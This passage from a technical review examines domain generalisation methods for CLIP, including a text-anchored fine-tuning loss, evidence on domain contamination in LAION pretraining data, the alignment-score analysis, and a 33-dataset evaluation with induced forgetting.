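RISE and VL2V lose most or all of their advantage on CLIP, as expected, because both transfer knowledge from CLIP to another network and a CLIP backbone already has that knowledge. CLIPood, which was designed for CLIP, gains more on CLIP than on the other two backbones. MIRO's score on CLIP comes from its original paper, and its rerun on DomainNet suggests that the score may be too low. However, MIRO also trailed the linear probe in Lyou and colleagues' own runs with CLIP on NICO++, at 89.3% compared with 90.2%. The table shows that methods can rank differently on different backbones, but not that gains always shrink on CLIP.

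The linear probe is a strong baseline. It averaged 75.7% on CLIP over all five datasets, about the same as CLIP-LoRA and above CoOp and DPL in the first table. CoOp had easily beaten a linear probe on ImageNet, but that probe was trained on only 16 photographs per class. The benchmarks here have several source domains and usually far more images per class, so a probe has much more training data.

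The text-anchored bottleneck is Lyou and colleagues' own method. They argue against keeping a model close to CLIP's image features, because those features encode style as well as content. They wrote detailed captions for PACS images, including descriptions of style, and compared the resulting text vectors with the image vectors. The image vectors contained a lot of information about the domain, while the text vectors contained almost none. When they trained other networks partly to imitate CLIP's image vectors, accuracy fell as the share of imitation in training rose.

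Their method fine-tunes the whole image encoder and keeps one fixed text vector t_k per class. It adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss on text similarities. Let z̄_k be the average of the unit-length image vectors of class k in a batch, and K the number of classes in the batch:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \frac{0.1}{K}\sum_k \cos(t_k, \bar z_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \bar z_k \rVert$$

The last term rewards long average vectors. The average of several unit vectors has length 1 only if they all point the same way, and two vectors 60 degrees apart have an average of length 0.87. The term therefore pushes the vectors for photographs and cartoons of horses close together. The middle term moves their average towards the text vector for "horse".

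On DomainNet with CLIP, cross-entropy alone gave 60.3%, close to Shu and colleagues' ERM result. Adding the last term raised this to 75.2%, and adding both terms gave 75.8%. Across the five datasets, the full method averaged 86.3%, more than seven points above the best earlier result in the comparison.

Gains of this size need independent confirmation. If accuracy on quickdraw were still about 21%, as with CLIPood, the other five DomainNet targets would have to average 87%, compared with CLIPood's 72%. It is hard to see how pulling the source images of each class together could raise accuracy so much on domains that were not in training. The coefficients of 0.1 and 1 came from experiments with a ResNet-50 on PACS and stayed the same everywhere else, so separate tuning on each dataset can't explain the gains.

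The evidence also only partly supports the explanation based on text. With a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome, replacing the text vectors with random ones lowered accuracy only from 79.0% to 76.6%, still above the previous best of 74.4%. On that dataset, having a fixed target for each class mattered more than what the target meant. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes compared with OfficeHome's 65, random vectors lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 36.4%, so the meaning of the class names seems to become important when there are many classes.

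## Whether CLIP has already seen the test domains

A high score on PACS sketches is not enough to establish that CLIP generalises to unfamiliar kinds of image. Pretraining may have given it features that carry over to them, or the pretraining data may have contained so many sketches that the target domain was never new.

### What makes CLIP robust

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible sources of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, the captions, the prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more accurate on its variants too, so they measured effective robustness, which corrects for this:

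$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{variant}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

The function β gives the accuracy on the variant expected of an ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNetV2, for example, most ImageNet models score 12 points lower than on ImageNet, while CLIP models lose only 6.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images and their text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

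Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, using a more varied set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust models. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or using other contrastive losses made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the size of the training set as the explanation. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied images. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on such images without labelling them by class.

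This result leaves open whether seeing many kinds of image teaches a model to cope with new kinds or just means that fewer kinds are new to it.

### Copies of test images and domain contamination

Pretraining data can contain copies or near-copies of a benchmark's test images. It can also contain different images in the same style. If the test set includes a sketch of a horse, for example, the pretraining data may include other sketches of horses, or sketches of teapots. This second kind of overlap is domain contamination, and deleting copies doesn't remove it.

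*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study that deleted the pretraining images most similar to several ImageNet test sets. CLIP still generalised well afterwards, which seemed to show that overlap with the test sets didn't explain its performance. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar depictions.

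To remove the whole domain, they started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and reduced it to 200 million by deleting near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected for each domain belonged to it. Because the thresholds were so strict, the classifier for natural images found only about four in ten of them. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the other 64% of the 200 million images as too uncertain.

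They also cleaned the test sets, because several mixed the two categories. In ImageNet-R and four of DomainNet's six domains, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite category.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on different selections of 57 million images. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets, in percent. The renditions come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and every DomainNet domain except real photographs.

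| Pretraining data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model pretrained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random selection. The random selection also contained many ambiguous images, but the second row rules these out as the main explanation, because replacing some natural images with renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random selection of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding more photographs would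 probably not close the gap, although OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as much data as the largest model here.

CLIP generalises to some extent without renditions, since 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. But some of that accuracy may come from contamination. If 2% of LAION-Natural was wrongly selected, it would contain more than a million wrongly selected images.

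The researchers also trained models on LAION-Rendition alone and on mixtures of renditions and natural images in different proportions. A small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of natural images did. A model trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The paper's main text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption recommends the reverse.

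These results cast doubt on scores for sketches, paintings and clip art in PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. They are less relevant to VLCS and TerraIncognita, where every domain contains only photographs. They also come from models that had no further training, whereas a model tested on PACS sketches has at least trained on paintings and cartoons.

### New domains and new combinations

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether training on several other styles can make up for a missing one. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on captioned ImageNet photographs combined with different parts of DomainNet. They tested every model on sketches of the same fixed set of classes, with all the DomainNet classes as possible answers. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

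| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and all other styles | 30.1 |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs, all other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Photographs, all other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Photographs, all other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

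The second row tests domain generalisation as the benchmarks define it. Adding the other styles closed 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, so CLIP can learn something about sketches from paintings and clip art, but much less than from sketches themselves.

The next three rows concern compositional generalisation, which means recognising a new combination of a familiar class and a familiar style. A model might be trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, then tested on sketches of dogs. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, which was to assign every sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in training. When they used sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closes 70% of the gap.

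Similarly, deleting near-copies of the test images from a CLIP model's web training data still leaves sketches of many other things. Kempf and colleagues suggest this could explain why the 2023 deletions did so little harm. So domain contamination can raise the score on PACS sketches even if the pretraining data contain no sketched horses.

Quickdraw was an exception. A model trained on some of its classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the others. Removing references to style from the captions brought the image vectors for doodles closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the other classes fell further, to 0.7%. Doodles also shared fewer of the network's important units with other styles than those styles shared with each other. CLIP seems to process doodles separately, so learning to recognise photographed dogs does little to help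 it recognise doodled ones.

The study also qualifies the earlier finding about captions. Ordinary classifiers became more robust as Kempf and colleagues added styles, but CLIP models were consistently better, possibly because of their richer captions. All of these experiments used about 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI used to train CLIP.

### The alignment score

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how much accuracy still depends on pretraining after fine-tuning on the source domains. They used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-400M. LAION is public, so they could search it for the image most similar to each target image.

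If CLIP's success depended on having seen similar pictures, this similarity should predict which target images a fine-tuned model gets right. It did so only weakly. A much better predictor was the alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between an image and its correct class name before fine-tuning:

$$s(x,y) = \cos\left(v^0, t_y^0\right)$$

Here v⁰ is the original model's vector for image x, and t_y⁰ is its text vector for a prompt such as "A photo of a horse". Teterwak and colleagues' alignment hypothesis is that a model will be accurate after fine-tuning if and only if this score was already high. In their experiments, accuracy rose from almost zero for the lowest scores to nearly 100% for the highest.

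They used the score to divide the target images of all five standard datasets:

| Alignment score | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | discarded | too many wrong labels |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | poorly aligned | – |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | well aligned | – |
| Above 0.40 | discarded | images often contain the class name as text |

They chose 0.21 because accuracy starts to rise clearly around there, and they acknowledge the choice is somewhat subjective. They trained each method on all the source images and applied the split only to the target images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets. MPA, like SWAD, averages the model's weights during training. The model in the last row was trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, and tested on the rest.

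| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood, which had the best overall average, lost 27.6 points and did no better on these images than a combination of two older methods. On the well-aligned images of PACS and OfficeHome, the best methods beat the model trained on the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP learned in pre-training and do not learn new features that generalise.

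ERM may look worse here than it should because its learning rate was ten times the one used by Shu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned CLIP averaged 76.7% on the same five datasets. CLIPood ran with the settings its developers recommend. The gap of more than 12 points between the two methods on all images is therefore probably due to differences in tuning as well as method.

The averages also depend heavily on TerraIncognita. The next table shows accuracy on poorly aligned images only.

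| Dataset | Zero-shot | ERM | CLIPood | Trained on the target as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.4 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| VLCS | 80.2 | 76.4 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| OfficeHome | 48.1 | 42.9 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 4.5 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 83.2 |
| DomainNet | 26.3 | 22.3 | 33.9 | 48.8 |

TerraIncognita accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between CLIPood and the model trained on the target. On the other four datasets, CLIPood averages 66.4% and the target-trained model 74.0%.

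With TerraIncognita excluded, CLIPood also beats zero-shot CLIP by 7.4 points on poorly aligned images but by less than half a point on well-aligned ones. Fine-tuning on the source domains helped most where pretraining had worked least well, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that methods only exploit existing knowledge. This pattern is partly a result of how the images were split. The alignment score is the similarity that zero-shot CLIP uses to score the correct class, so CLIP is likely to misclassify low-scoring images, which leaves more errors for fine-tuning to correct.

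The PACS counts show the same pattern. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood corrected 62 of zero-shot CLIP's 160 errors and introduced 15 new ones. On the well-aligned images, it corrected 70 errors but introduced 179.

Teterwak and colleagues did not test MixUp, GroupDRO, VREx or learned prompts, so we can only infer how their findings apply to these methods. GroupDRO and VREx, when used for full fine-tuning, would probably also do much worse on poorly aligned images, since every method in the study did. The effect of learned prompts is harder to predict. A better prompt could raise the alignment score if the text vector is the problem, as it may be for rare animals such as bobcats, but it could not help if the image vector contains too little information about the object.

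### Unseen images or hard images

Low alignment does not necessarily mean that an image was missing from pretraining. The image may simply be hard to classify.

Several of Teterwak and colleagues' own results suggest this. They used a language model to describe how the two groups of images differ, and in the poorly aligned group the surroundings were often more prominent than the labelled object. Some pictures labelled "car" mostly showed historic buildings, and some labelled "bed" showed a whole child's bedroom. Images with larger objects generally had higher alignment scores, except in TerraIncognita.

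Wrong labels also remain in the poorly aligned group. In samples with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, the researchers judged 23% of labels wrong in TerraIncognita, 12% in OfficeHome and 11% in DomainNet. On VLCS, by contrast, the filter probably discarded many correctly labelled but difficult pictures. It removed 12.4% of the images, although only 9% of those sampled just below the cut-off had wrong labels.

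The model trained on the target domain also scored 15.2 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. Unfamiliarity with the domain can't explain this drop, which is more than half the size of CLIPood's.

A test with another backbone gave an ambiguous result. Teterwak and colleagues kept the split based on OpenCLIP and applied MIRO with MPA to DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. On OfficeHome, DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the well-aligned images and 58.9% on the others, close to OpenCLIP's 90.7% and 60.0%. They attribute the similarity to the two models' similar web data, but one would expect the same result if the less aligned images were simply harder. A network trained from scratch could help separate these explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 this way, but they report only its average over all images, 28.0%, and not separate scores for the two groups.

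Splitting the images by their similarity to LAION comes closer to testing whether CLIP has seen them, and it gave smaller differences in accuracy. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the less similar ones. On DomainNet, it was 61.4% and 55.3%. On VLCS, accuracy was higher for the less similar images. The researchers found exact copies of target images in LAION, but similarity to LAION was a poor predictor of accuracy.

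This is consistent with the results on renditions. Teterwak and colleagues compared individual images using a model pretrained on many renditions, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed most renditions from the pretraining data. Even when a sketch has no close match in LAION, the millions of other renditions there can still help the model classify it.

The reason for low alignment seems to vary by dataset. On the poorly aligned images of OfficeHome, training on the target domain gave no advantage over CLIPood, so many of those images are probably hard or mislabelled. On those of TerraIncognita, training on the target domain raised accuracy from 19.9% to 83.2%, which shows that a model can learn to classify them and that CLIPood lacks information about the particular camera site.

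### Evaluation on 33 datasets

In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a harder test than the standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including ImageNet's validation images, four ImageNet variants, tumour slides, satellite images, house numbers and the separate domains of PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Many datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so the test goes beyond domain generalisation in the strict sense.

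Each dataset received a score for how unfamiliar it is, the average of an image part and a text part. The image part comes from a model whose uncertainty increases on images unlike those in ImageNet. For the text part, CLIP classifies the dataset's images using the class names of both the dataset and ImageNet, and the total probability given to the dataset's names is the text score. If the dataset's classes are very different from ImageNet's, most of the probability should go to the dataset's names.

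Higher scores went with worse performance after fine-tuning (correlation −0.76). The correlation was −0.61 for the text part alone and only −0.10 for the image part, so new classes seem to matter more here than new styles. The score measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data, so a dataset can score high even if CLIP saw thousands of similar pictures.

On the most unfamiliar datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP. CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen CLIP, did best there, gaining around one or two points.

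Son and colleagues then tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, to imitate a model that had not seen certain domains. They trained the image encoder so that a classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 captioned images. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on quickdraw. The forgetting was incomplete on sketches and not very selective, since average accuracy on the 33 test datasets, which do not include DomainNet, also fell from 51.1% to 45.5%.

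They fine-tuned this altered model on ImageNet and tested it on the ImageNet variants. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, after forgetting | 48.8 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8 | 58.4 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 52.6 |
| CoOp | 53.3 | 46.2 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 52.8 |
| MIRO | 74.1 | 62.7 | 35.7 | 7.3 | 33.2 |
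| WiSE-FT | 72.9 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 43.0 |
| CLIPood | 69.0 | 58.2 | 35.3 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.1 | 63.9 | 42.2 | 22.9 | 62.2 |

WiSE-FT, MIRO and CLIPood are all designed to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, and all three did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-R. This would be expected if their usual advantage depends on CLIP having already been trained on the target domain. CoOp, the only one of this report's four methods in the study, improved on zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2 but scored below it on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. Those two drops are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the altered model lower zero-shot scores, 27.4% on ImageNet Sketch and 15.1% on ImageNet-A, and CoOp scored higher than both.

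CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' own method, adds a second output layer, called the domain head, to the image encoder. The domain head learns to recognise style from 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, each with a written description. Training penalises correlation between the domain head's output and the usual output, which discourages the classifier from relying on style. At test time, the model uses only the usual output.

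After forgetting, and with the 595,000 captioned images added to the training data, CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 49.0%. Adding the captioned images had a larger effect, raising ordinary fine-tuning from 43.6% with ImageNet alone to 49.0%. Son and colleagues compared CLIP-DCA's settings by their accuracy on the same 33 datasets, which is oracle selection. Its average ranged from 49.0% to 52.1% depending on the settings, so a poor choice would have done no better than ordinary fine-tuning.
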